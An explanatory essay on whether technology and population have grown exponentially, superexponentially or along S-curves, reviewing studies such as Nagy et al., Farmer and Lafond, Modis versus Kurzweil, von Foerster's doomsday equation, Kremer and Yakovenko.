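A technology's improvement can look exponential over thirty years even if its growth rate is rising over a longer period. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) looked for such long-term trends in storage, bandwidth and computation, measuring each in absolute terms and per dollar. Five of the six series start in the nineteenth century. The storage series run from punch cards to optical disks, and the computing series from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. The group used only data points that set a new record, so each series tracks the best performance achieved to date.

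An earlier analysis of the same data, by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, had assumed that all six trends were exponential. Nagy and colleagues instead fitted a more flexible formula, in which y is performance, t is the date, and α, β and λ are numbers estimated from the data:

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ).

It solves y′ = βy^(1−λ), which is Sandberg's growth equation with φ = 1 − λ. When λ is zero, growth is exponential. When λ is negative, growth is hyperbolic and the doubling time shrinks by 0.693 × |λ| years each year. With λ = −0.1, for example, a doubling time of seven years would reach zero in about a century.

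The estimated λ was below zero by a statistically significant margin for all six measures, so the group rejected exponential growth in favour of shrinking doubling times. The formula also gives a date for a finite-time singularity in each measure, but these dates were far too uncertain to use.

Nagy and colleagues rejected the single exponential but could not establish that the hyperbola was the right curve. They also tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a two-piece exponential, which grows at one constant rate until a break and at another afterwards. They compared the curves using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable numbers. The two-piece curve beat the hyperbola on five of six measures, and the hyperbola beat the double exponential on four. These differences were all too small to show which curve was right, although the curves diverge widely when extended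 a few decades into the future.

Whether progress is still accelerating depends on which of these curves is right. Progress keeps speeding up on a hyperbola or a double exponential, but on a two-piece exponential it sped up once and has continued at a steady rate since. The economist William Nordhaus found a break of this kind in computing around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. Nagy and colleagues distrust the two-piece curve as a forecasting tool because a trend that has broken once could break again. That is a good reason to be cautious about the future, but it doesn't make it less likely that the past break occurred.

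Their result is therefore strong evidence against a constant rate of improvement from the nineteenth century to the twenty-first, but much weaker evidence that computing was still speeding up at the end of that period. Koh and Magee published their data in 2006, too early to show much of the slowdown in some kinds of hardware. Farmer, Nagy's coauthor on the 2011 study, later wrote with Lafond that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

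### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

Because a curve that fits past data closely can still forecast badly, Farmer and Lafond tested Moore's law by hindcasting, or forecasting from a past date using only the data available at that date. They took 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, and estimated each one's trend from five yearly changes in cost. This produced 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

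Their version of Moore's law is a random walk with drift. Let y be the natural logarithm of the cost. Each year, y changes by the drift μ plus a random shock:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock.

The shocks average zero, have a standard deviation of K, and don't fade. If a shortage raises the price by 20 percent, the model's forecast for every later price also rises by 20 percent. Forecasters more commonly fit a straight line to the logarithms of past costs and expect the price to return to that line after any departure. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

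Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from m past changes and forecasts τ (tau) years ahead by adding τ times the estimated drift to today's value. In the model, the error of this forecast grows with the horizon for two reasons.

1. New shocks arrive each year. Each has a variance of K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so τ years of them contribute K²τ.
2. The estimated drift is itself slightly wrong. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies this mistake by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², so it contributes K²τ²/m.

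The past shocks that distorted the estimate are independent of the shocks still to come, so the two contributions add up to

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

New surprises account for most of the forecast error until the forecast horizon, τ, equals the number of years of data, m. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the trend contributes more. With 33 years of data, for example, this happens when forecasting more than 33 years ahead.

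For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. For a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/33) = 0.293, so the standard deviation is 0.54. The middle forecast for 2023 is $0.82 × e^(−1), or $0.30 a watt. Two standard deviations on the logarithmic scale equal a factor of e^1.08, or almost 3, so the range runs from about $0.10 to $0.89.

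| Forecast from 2013 for | Middle forecast, per watt | Range from the simple formula | Range if shocks persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55–1.01 | $0.55–1.01 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.24–1.02 | $0.19–1.28 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.10–0.89 | $0.07–1.29 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.03–0.69 | $0.02–1.18 |

The last column is there because the simple formula underestimated forecast errors. Across the 53 technologies, the squared errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond concluded that unusually high or low price changes in one year tend to carry over into the next, and they added a parameter for this, set at 0.63 to match the observed errors. With it, the chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is about 5 percent, compared with about 1 percent under the simple formula.

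The value of 0.63 is not fully convincing. When Farmer and Lafond estimated the spillover directly from the cost series, it averaged only about 0.25. The larger value may be compensating for something the model leaves out, such as changing trends. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that the model may be misspecified and that most of their series are too short to tell.

The hindcasts also provide indirect evidence about acceleration. If technologies were generally improving faster over time, costs would turn out lower than forecasts based on past rates. At horizons beyond 11 years, costs instead tended to be slightly higher than forecast, though there are fewer forecasts that far ahead. Forecasts were also more accurate when they used up to 16 years of past data instead of 4, which would be surprising if rates were changing quickly. Over one or two decades, then, a constant rate described these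 technologies' progress fairly well, though progress tended to slow slightly.

Technologies that improved faster were harder to predict. When one technology's costs fell 10 percentage points a year faster than another's, its yearly shocks were typically about 7.6 points larger. Farmer and Lafond don't know why, but they suggest that investors may be accepting more risk for higher returns, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

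### Hardware trends that broke

Several of the best-known trends in computing had already slowed or stopped by the early 2010s. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, which Rieber wrote with Luke Muehlhauser, collects examples in response to popular books that describe all information technology as exponential.

Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes per second, stopped growing exponentially in 2004 for physical reasons. Manufacturers kept adding transistors but used them to put several processors on one chip. Kurzweil's 2005 book included a graph that extended the clock-speed trend to 2016 using a 2002 industry forecast, but actual speeds fell far short of it. The number of computations per dollar, which matters more to most buyers, was still growing exponentially when Rieber wrote.

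Growth in the capacity of DRAM, the main memory of computers, slowed in stages. For about twenty years, manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of their chips every three years, a doubling time of 18 months. After 1998 the doubling time was two years, and between 2006 and 2010 capacity doubled only once. Nagy and colleagues found the opposite pattern, but their storage series did not include DRAM. The price of SRAM, a faster kind of memory, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards. Progress in supercomputers may also have slowed, as Denning (2017) reported, but because the market for them was growing more slowly.

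Hard disk prices had been falling exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed fairly flat for the next few years, rather than dropping back to their earlier trend line. This fits a random walk better than a fixed trend with temporary departures. But the flatness also suggests that the drift itself had changed, which the flood alone does not explain.

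In *Moore's Law is dead, says Gordon Moore*, a news report from forty years after his first article, Moore said that his trend "can't continue forever" because transistors were approaching the size of atoms. He gave it another 10 to 20 years before it reached a fundamental limit. Tuomi argues that exponential growth makes such dates easy to predict, because even a tenfold mistake about the limit would shift the date by a few months at most. The shift would actually be about five years at a doubling time of 18 months, because growing tenfold takes 3.3 doublings.

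### The dispute between Tuomi and Kurzweil

Tuomi's larger claim in 2002 was that Moore's law could not be about to end because it "never was valid". He argued that people had made the law appear to hold by changing what it measured and choosing data that fit. One of his examples is Moore's own 1975 review. Moore calculated that chips had become about 20 times larger since 1959 and their components about 32 times denser, which together explain a 640-fold increase in components per chip. He credited the remaining factor of 100 to clever design and arrived at a chip with 64,000 components, almost exactly what he had predicted. But his example chip was a memory device that stored 16,384 bits, and his graph placed it at about 32,000 components.

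The economist Arnold Kling read Tuomi's data as showing a doubling time closer to three years than to 18 months, whichever version of Moore's law one tests. Forecasts like Kurzweil's depend heavily on this figure, because over twenty years, doubling every three years gives about a 100-fold improvement, while doubling every 18 months gives about a 10,000-fold improvement.

Kurzweil replied that, if Tuomi were right, two computers he had used could never have existed. One was a machine at MIT in 1967 that cost several million dollars and carried out 250,000 instructions per second. The other, which he had recently bought for $2,000, carried out a billion. He accused Tuomi of trying to prove that progress in information technology was linear. Rieber points out that Tuomi had not claimed this. Tuomi was using "exponential" in the strict sense of a constant growth rate, while Kurzweil was using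 it loosely for very rapid growth.

If the first of Kurzweil's two computers cost $4 million and he bought the second in about 2003, performance per dollar grew roughly eight-millionfold between them, doubling every 19 months on average. But any two points fit an exponential curve, a hyperbola, an S-curve or a series of fits and starts equally well. Kurzweil was right that the change was enormous, but as Tuomi pointed out, its size did not prove that it followed a regular law.

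The same distinction explains why Our World in Data finds that Moore's law held for fifty years while Tuomi finds that it never did. A fourfold error is hard to see on a chart that spans a factor of many millions, but it meant that a chip with 16,000 components in 1975 was two years behind the original law's schedule. Farmer and Lafond's method avoids this disagreement by estimating how far costs are likely to stray from an exponential trend, instead of testing whether the trend is exponential.

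### Eight hundred years of small arms

For some technologies, it isn't even clear what to measure. *Discovering a Regularity* (Kott, Perconti and Leslie, 2019) covers more than 120 infantry weapons, from medieval longbows to modern assault rifles. No single characteristic improved steadily. Based on the figures it lists, the projectile's energy at launch was about 110 joules for a longbow of 1180, about 3,400 for a Brown Bess musket of 1722, and about 1,700 for an assault rifle of 2008.

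They therefore built a composite score from muzzle velocity V, effective range D, projectile mass M and rate of fire R:

score = 0.0000011 × V² × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39.

On this score, the longbow gets about 29, the Brown Bess about 1,100 and the assault rifle about 1.1 million. An early hand cannon from 1350 gets only about 5, so the first firearms scored lower than the longbow. The score has grown faster than exponentially, with its doubling time falling from about 180 years in 1300 to 36 years in 1700 and 23 years in 2000. Kott and colleagues believe this is the longest exponential or super-exponential trend reported for any technology.

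The main problem is that they looked for a score that would produce a regular trend. A computer adjusted the powers in the formula and the shape of the curve together until they matched. Other powers would give other shapes, and the data are barely enough to tell them apart. A plain exponential explained 94 percent of the variation in its own version of the score, and the super-exponential curve they preferred explained 96 percent in its own. They rejected the exponential largely because its score gave almost no weight to the rate of fire, which they considered implausible. A two-piece exponential with a break in 1832 did better on their main statistical test than the curve they chose, but worse at forecasting later weapons from earlier ones.

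Kott and colleagues call the score a "figure of regularity", leave open whether it measures performance, and warn that raising it would not necessarily make a better weapon. The series shows that a smooth accelerating curve can describe eight centuries of small arms, but it is weak evidence that the weapons themselves improved that way.

### Which technologies get counted

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not clearly fallen. The 13 included nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar, gas pipelines and Brazilian ethanol. Dropping them was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but the remaining 53 cannot show how common improvement is. Farmer and Lafond also mention more than a hundred minerals whose prices all changed by less than a factor of ten over a century.

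The database was already a selected sample. Its compilers took whatever cost series they could find in published work, and many of the chemicals came from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book about this kind of cost decline. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their sample, which comes from the same database, is not representative. Authors who write about falling costs tend to choose products whose costs fell, and a product that fails in its first few years seldom leaves a series long enough to analyse.

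The effect on the forecasts is harder to see. Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies to keep by looking at each complete series, including the years they later used to test the forecasts. A technology that got cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten could drop out of the sample, and its worst forecasts would not be counted. They checked that their results held when they removed half of the technologies at random, but the remaining technologies had all passed the same test. The real uncertainty about a new technology is therefore probably larger than their formula gives. A planner in the late 1950s, when nuclear power and solar cells were both new, could not have known which of them would later qualify for the sample.

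## Telling an exponential from the start of an S-curve

Farmer and Lafond's method gives a range for future costs but assumes that the underlying trend has no ceiling. Modis (2012) argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve. He starts from a law of natural growth, in which the rate of growth is proportional to both the growth already achieved and the growth still to come. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply faster and faster while there is plenty of grass, then more slowly as their number nears what the field can feed.

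Kurzweil agrees that no physical process grows exponentially forever. They disagree about how far away the ceiling is, and Modis offers a number.

### The 13 percent limit

Modis compares an S-curve with the exponential it follows while it is far below its ceiling. If the S-curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p) of the S-curve's value. The gap is 1 percent when p is 1 percent, 11 percent when p is 10 percent, and 15 percent when p is 13 percent. Modis thinks most people would notice a gap of 15 percent. A process that still looks exponential would therefore be at 13 percent of its ceiling or less, and could grow to at least 7.7 times its present size.

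That is only a minimum. To get a maximum, Modis uses Kurzweil's idea of a "knee", the point where an exponential seems to shoot upwards. An exponential has no real knee, so Modis redefines it as the point when growth starts to have a serious impact on society. He assumes that nothing can have such an impact below 10 percent of its final size, and compares this to a tree seedling, which rabbits can still eat when it is less than a tenth of its full height. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, he concludes that any trend now approaching its knee can still grow by a factor of 7 to 10, which he does not find alarming.

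The maximum depends entirely on the seedling analogy, and computer chips are a counterexample. At one doubling every two years, an Intel processor from 1991 had about a thousandth as many transistors as one from 2011, yet personal computers had already changed office work by 1991. Modis also expected the number of transistors per chip to grow less than eightfold after about 2012. But Our World in Data plots a nearly straight line that continues past 2020, which implies roughly a 16-fold increase in eight years.

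The minimum is doubtful too, because observers don't know which exponential the S-curve started on and have to fit one to the data. The fitted exponential stays closer to the S-curve than the original does. In Modis's own data on American oil, an exponential fitted about as well as an S-curve until 1951, when cumulative production had already reached about 20 percent of the estimated ceiling.

### One set of data, two ceilings

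A logistic curve's growth rate, k(1 − X/K), falls only from 99 to 90 percent of its initial value as X grows tenfold, from 1 to 10 percent of the ceiling K.

Suppose somebody measures a quantity once a year, with errors of about 5 percent, and fits two S-curves to the results, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 10,000.

| Year | Measured | Curve with ceiling 100 | Curve with ceiling 10,000 |
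|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 2.20 | 2.18 |
| 3 | 3.10 | 3.24 | 3.21 |
| 4 | 4.90 | 4.76 | 4.71 |
| 5 | 6.70 | 6.95 | 6.92 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| 8 | – | 20 | 22 |
| 12 | – | 55 | 101 |
| 20 | – | 97 | 1,824 |

Both curves typically miss the measurements by about 4 percent, and they never differ from each other by more than 1.5 percent in the measured years. The second curve's ceiling is 100 times higher, but a small difference in k keeps the two curves close over this period. The first curve has a k of 0.40, and its growth rate falls from 0.396 to 0.36 over the six years. The second has a k of 0.385, and its growth rate hardly changes. By year 20, the second curve is 19 times higher than the first.

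R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve explains, does not distinguish the two curves here, because it is 0.997 for both when measured on the logarithms. When a series has grown tenfold, almost any curve that rises by the same amount will explain nearly all the variation. Modis criticises Kurzweil for relying on an R² close to 1 when he described American output as exponential. Ge and colleagues make a similar objection about AI time horizons, where an exponential has an R² of 0.98 but an S-curve that is already slowing also fits.

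Modis's own fits to world population illustrate the problem. His curve for 1900 to 2009 levels off this century, below 10 billion people. His curve for the past 2,000 years approaches a ceiling of 1.75 trillion around the year 2700. He gives an uncertainty of up to 75 percent for the second ceiling, but even the bottom of that range, about 440 billion, is more than forty times the first ceiling. The stated uncertainty covers errors in fitting that curve, not the possibility that it is the wrong curve.

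*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data from an S-curve contain plenty of information about the force that drives growth but very little about the force that slows it. Three perfect measurements would be enough to identify a logistic curve, but only if the process really is logistic. The paper also describes S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from the exponential stretch would fit a ceiling of 0.5, 1, 2 or 5 equally well.

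This could be true of new products. If enthusiasts buy first and their habits differ from everybody else's, their purchases give no information about how many other people will eventually buy.

### What would settle the question

A measured fall in the growth rate is the most direct evidence of an S-curve. In a logistic process, the percentage growth rate falls linearly as the quantity grows, reaching zero at the ceiling. But this pattern becomes clear only after substantial growth, and Sandberg and colleagues find that forecasts are usually poor unless the data run from before the midpoint to after it.

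A falling growth rate does not prove that a ceiling is near, because growth may settle at a lower rate. Moore predicted such a change in 1975, when he lengthened his doubling time to two years. He could predict it because he knew what was driving the growth. According to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest, he expected features to keep getting finer and chips to keep getting larger, but thought gains from cleverer design would run out within four or five years.

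An independently known limit also helps distinguish the two, as when an epidemic can't infect more people than exist. Most technologies have no such easily calculated limit, and engineers have often mistaken difficulties for limits. Many assumed that optical lithography, which uses light to print circuits on chips, could not produce features smaller than 0.25 micrometres. According to SemiWiki, a semiconductor news site, that assumption was the main reason for an expensive detour into X-ray lithography. Optical methods eventually reached the 14-nanometre generation, nominally about 18 times finer. The economist Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, had already written of the technology's "unexpectedly long old age".

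The supposed limit came from a formula in which the smallest printable feature equals a factor called k₁ times the wavelength of the light, divided by the lens's light-gathering power. Engineers improved the masks, the light-sensitive coatings and the software, and Goossens, a lithography specialist, reports that k₁ fell from about 1.00 to below 0.30. That drop alone made features more than three times finer.

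Growth can also stop well before it reaches a physical limit. Semiconductor Digest gives the speed of airliners as an example of an exponential trend that ended for economic reasons. Concorde showed that airliners could fly faster than sound. *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector* (Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes, 2017) finds that nuclear and hydroelectric production have followed logistic curves.

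The strongest test is to check a forecast against later data, and S-curves have a mixed record on it. Modis fitted one to AIDS deaths in the United States up to 1988, when some people feared for humanity's survival, and projected that AIDS would level off at 2.3 percent of all deaths in the late 1990s. The share stopped rising by about 1995, close to that level, and then fell as treatment improved.

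Other forecasts failed. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but Sandberg and colleagues note that it kept rising. They also cite a July 2020 study that forecast a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) argue in *Predictability* that nobody can calculate an epidemic's turning point with certainty before it arrives.

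These mistakes tend to be underestimates. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated outbreak, the estimated turning point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real turning point arrived. Early estimates of the ceiling also tend towards about twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating an estimate made before the turning point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth slows sharply from the start.

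Researchers have disagreed in this way about installed wind and solar capacity. Hansen and colleagues saw logistic slowing in the data up to 2015 and made a pessimistic forecast. Rypdal (2017), in *Can Limits to Growth in the Renewable Energy Sector be Inferred*, countered that the data were not enough to distinguish a logistic curve from an exponential. The journal did not accept the revised version of his preprint, but the table above illustrates his objection.

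### Stacked S-curves

Even if every technology follows an S-curve, a series of S-curves might still produce exponential growth. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the long trends in transistors and hard disks as several S-curves on top of one another. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) adds that short stretches of a noisy exponential can look like S-curves that do not hold up over longer periods.

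This is Kurzweil's idea of successive paradigms, his main defence in a reply printed with Modis's chapter. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could go no further, then switched to transistors and later to integrated circuits. He says the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys grew at least exponentially throughout this period. He estimates that the laws of physics allow a further improvement of trillions of times. But even a trillionfold improvement is only 40 doublings, which would take 60 years at 18 months each.

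Modis replies that a stack of S-curves also has a ceiling, because the small curves together trace a larger one. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four phases, and the building of Italy's railways, which came in three. No new method could remove the limit in either case, because the number of stable elements and the size of Italy are fixed. Computing may have a comparable limit, but estimating the ceiling of a large S-curve from its early part is no easier than doing so for a small one.

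The defence also requires new methods to arrive at the right intervals and be the right size. In the next table, the first new curve arrives after seven years.

| Effect of each new S-curve | Time between new curves | Growth of the whole stack |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the total by 10 | Always 7 years | Exponential, doubling every 2.1 years |
| Multiplies the total by 10 | 10 percent longer each time | Slower than exponential |
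| Multiplies the total by 10 | Half as long each time | Hyperbolic, with a singularity after 14 years |
| Adds the same amount | Always 7 years | Linear |

Only the first row gives an exponential. In the growth equation X′ = gX^φ, exponential growth requires φ to be exactly 1, which economists call a "knife-edge" case, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Other combinations of size and timing could also produce an exponential, for instance if larger jumps made up for longer waits, but the two would have to stay matched.

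Ge and colleagues prove a related result for technologies whose effects multiply. They take a fixed number of S-curves, all growing from the start, with evenly spaced midpoints. With five curves, their combined effect at first grows five times as fast as a single curve. Each time a curve levels off, the growth rate drops by about a fifth of its original value, until it reaches zero. Keeping the rate constant would take a new curve for each one that levels off.

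The chip industry's progress may have been this regular partly because companies used Moore's law to plan their research, according to *The real cost of sequencing*. Many firms were working towards the same dates, which helped new methods arrive roughly on schedule. This might not last, according to the same paper, because the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. Similar regularity in other technologies would need a separate explanation.

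Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, looked for separate S-curves in the number of transistors per square millimetre on Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013. They found six, with midpoints 6 to 11 years apart (1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008). Each new curve raised density by a factor of roughly 8 to 22. Together the curves are fairly close to an exponential, with density doubling about every 27 months on average. But at least three years of almost no growth followed each rise, which supports Modis's claim that such series include slow periods.

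The six curves fitted better than a two-piece exponential, even after a penalty for their many extra parameters. But Burg and Ausubel used a procedure that searched for steep rises followed by plateaus. Their data also come from only two companies, so some of the steps may reflect when those companies released new products.

Burg and Ausubel found that miniaturisation had slowed substantially since 2000, although chips kept gaining transistors partly because they got larger. They fitted a single S-curve to the midpoints of the six waves, which suggested that density would level off after one or two more. They call this step speculative, and six points are weak evidence for where the ceiling lies.

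## Population and output over ten thousand years

Estimates of the world's population reach back to the Stone Age, whereas the records for chips and solar panels cover decades. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, lists about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1, 610 million in 1700 and 5.3 billion in 1990. If the population had kept growing after the year 1 at its average rate for the previous ten thousand years, it would have reached only about 360 million by 1990. Growth over the whole period was clearly faster than exponential. Researchers still dispute whether it sped up smoothly, so that one equation can describe it, or in a few separate jumps.

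### More people, more ideas

Economists who favour a single equation explain the acceleration with a feedback loop. An invention takes the same effort to make however many people use it, so a larger population, which has more potential inventors, improves technology faster. Better technology produces more food, and for most of history more food led to more people rather than richer people. Ashraf and Galor (2011) found that better technology had no significant effect on income per person before 1500, which supports this last step.

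Kremer's simplest model expresses the loop as an equation. Let N be the population and A the level of technology. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds a little less output than the one before, and total output is A × N^α, with α below 1. Two further assumptions complete the model.

1. Population grows or shrinks until income per person returns to a fixed level. This makes N proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)), so the growth rate of N equals the growth rate of A divided by 1 − α.
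2. Each person is equally likely to invent something, whatever the size of the population. The growth rate of A is then gN, where g is a constant.

Together they give a population growth rate of gN/(1 − α). If C stands for (1 − α)/g, then

dN/dt = N²/C.

Dividing both sides by N² shows that 1/N falls by the same amount, 1/C, every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line must reach zero at some date T, so 1/N = (T − t)/C and

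N = C/(T − t).

This is the hyperbola from the first section. Its growth rate is 1/(T − t), so each doubling of the population takes half the time remaining until T.

The second assumption is generous, because it means that a constant population would improve technology by a constant percentage forever. The economist Charles Jones proposed a weaker version, A′ = gNA^φ, in which φ has the same role as in Sandberg's equation and can be below 1. When it is, a constant population makes ever smaller percentage gains, but the loop still produces super-exponential growth. If φ is zero and α is two thirds, for example, the population's growth rate is proportional to N^(2/3) instead of N, and population still reaches infinity at a finite date. Hyperbolic growth therefore doesn't require each idea to make the next one easier, as long as population keeps growing in response to new ideas.

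### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had arrived at almost the same equation three decades earlier. They worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois and had no economic model. They argued that animals compete more as their numbers rise, whereas people can communicate and form a coalition against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958:

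N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is practically a simple hyperbola. The estimates typically differed from the curve by 7 percent. The date 2026.87 falls on Friday, 13 November 2026, but the fit was uncertain by 5.5 years either way. The exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" calculates that Charlemagne could have predicted its date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It says that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but will be "squeezed to death". According to TIME, von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population. He wanted governments to hold the population steady with a control mechanism, which the paper calls a "peoplo-stat". Von Foerster, who had three children, suggested heavy taxes on families with more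 than two.

For about thirty years, the actual population stayed ahead of the formula. For 1990, the formula gives 5.0 billion people, while Kremer's table has 5.3 billion. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". After that, the formula gave numbers that were far too high. It gives about 47 billion for the start of 2023, almost six times the actual number, and about 1.7 trillion for early October 2026, five weeks before doomsday. The stated uncertainty in the date doesn't explain the error. Moving doomsday to 2032, the late end of the range, and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged would still give nearly 20 billion for 2023.

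### A break around 1700

Yakovenko (2025) repeated the exercise in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* with data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He plotted 1/N, where N is population, against time, so that hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line and a change of regime as a bend.

He found such a bend. From 10,000 to 3000 BC, the population grew roughly exponentially, multiplying by about 2.7 every 2,800 years, or doubling about every 1,900 years. (His abstract gives 2,080 years, but only 2,800 agrees with the other numbers in the paper.) Growth then slowly became super-exponential. The curve for this era has its singularity in 3130 and would have produced only about 0.8 billion people by now. Around 1700 the line became about four times steeper, and the new line pointed to a singularity in 2030, with a C of 2.63 × 10¹¹.

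The next table compares both hyperbolas with population estimates from Kremer for 1900 to 1990 and from Yakovenko for 2023.

| Year | Von Foerster's formula | 2.63 × 10¹¹/(2030 − t) | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 2.0 billion | 1.63 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.8 billion | 3.02 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 6.6 billion | 5.33 billion |
| 2023 | 47 billion | 37.6 billion | 8.06 billion |

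The simple form of Yakovenko's hyperbola is already about a quarter too high in 1900 and 1960. His full equation adds two terms, one for the years just after 1700 and one for the recent slowdown, and comes within about 10 percent of each estimate in the table.

Population probably began to depart from the hyperbola before 2000, though Yakovenko dates the departure later. On a hyperbola the growth rate has to keep rising, but in Kremer's table it peaked at 2.0 percent a year in the 1960s and fell to 1.8 percent in the 1980s. A hyperbola with a singularity in 2030 would have required growth of 14 percent a year by 2023, about seven times that peak.

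The break around 1700 is less certain than the departure. Yakovenko attributes it to fossil fuels because atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000, by about 17.7 parts per million for every additional billion people. But other parts of the Industrial Revolution grew over the same period, so this correlation alone doesn't show that fossil fuels caused the break. When Kremer tested for a break in 1800, the result depended on whether he included the years after 1960.

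Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, rejects any break in the trend before about 1950. He argues that a hyperbola always looks flat at first and explosive later, so people mistake one process for two. Charts can mislead in this way, but that doesn't show that one hyperbola fits all of the data. Extending the hyperbola he fits to the years since AD 1 back to 10,000 BC gives a population of about 19 million, almost five times Kremer's figure.

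Yakovenko also forecasts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to about 5.8 billion by 2062. This forecast deserves little weight. He borrowed the formula from physics, where it keeps a curve from reaching infinity. The formula always puts the peak at the singularity date and makes the decline mirror the rise, and it does not include births, deaths or ages. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. According to Nielsen, the world took 13 years to grow from 6 to 7 billion people, or about 77 million a year. At that pace, the population would have passed Yakovenko's maximum in 2025.

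### Kremer's tests

If the loop is right, the population growth rate should be proportional to population. Kremer tested this with 37 periods that began between one million BC and 1980. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points of extra yearly growth, and a linear fit explained 92 percent of the variation in growth rates.

| Start of period | Population | Actual growth per year | Growth at 0.52 points per billion |
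|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 BC | 7 million | 0.07% | 0.004% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 million | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% | 0.32% |
| 1900 | 1.63 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.02 billion | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1980 | 4.45 billion | 1.81% | 2.33% |

The line fits the data well from 1000 to 1900 but poorly before that. In 4000 BC the population was growing almost twenty times as fast as the line implies. It grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 200 BC but by only 0.03 percent a year between AD 1 and 800, even though there were more people to have ideas. These discrepancies hardly affect the 92 percent figure because ancient growth rates were all tiny compared with modern ones. Kremer noticed signs of faster growth before 200 BC than his model predicts and suggested that people may still have been settling empty land.

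He also pointed out that random errors in the population data would work against his finding that smaller populations grew more slowly. If historians underestimate the population at some date, growth after that date will look too fast, so these errors make small populations seem to grow quickly.

Kremer's second test compares isolated regions, so it doesn't depend on a long series of estimates. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off several regions from one another for thousands of years. If they started with similar technology and population density, the largest region would have had the most inventors and should have been the most advanced when contact resumed around 1500.

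| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, while Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If land area made no difference, the four regions that still had inhabitants would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order.

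This is probably the best evidence that population size affected technology before the industrial era, but it comes from very few cases. Larger landmasses also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so land area may have helped in other ways. Kremer's equation fits the order of the regions' population densities better than it fits the densities themselves. When he adjusted it to match Europe, Asia and Africa, it gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of his estimate. That adjustment also required population to affect growth about six times as strongly as in his first test.

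### Hanson's growth modes

Economists prefer to track output rather than population, because modern growth has gone largely into higher incomes. But nobody measured world output before the last century or two. The economist Brad De Long estimated earlier output from population, relying on the fact that income per person stayed close to subsistence. Early output figures are therefore derived mostly from population figures and can't independently confirm the acceleration.

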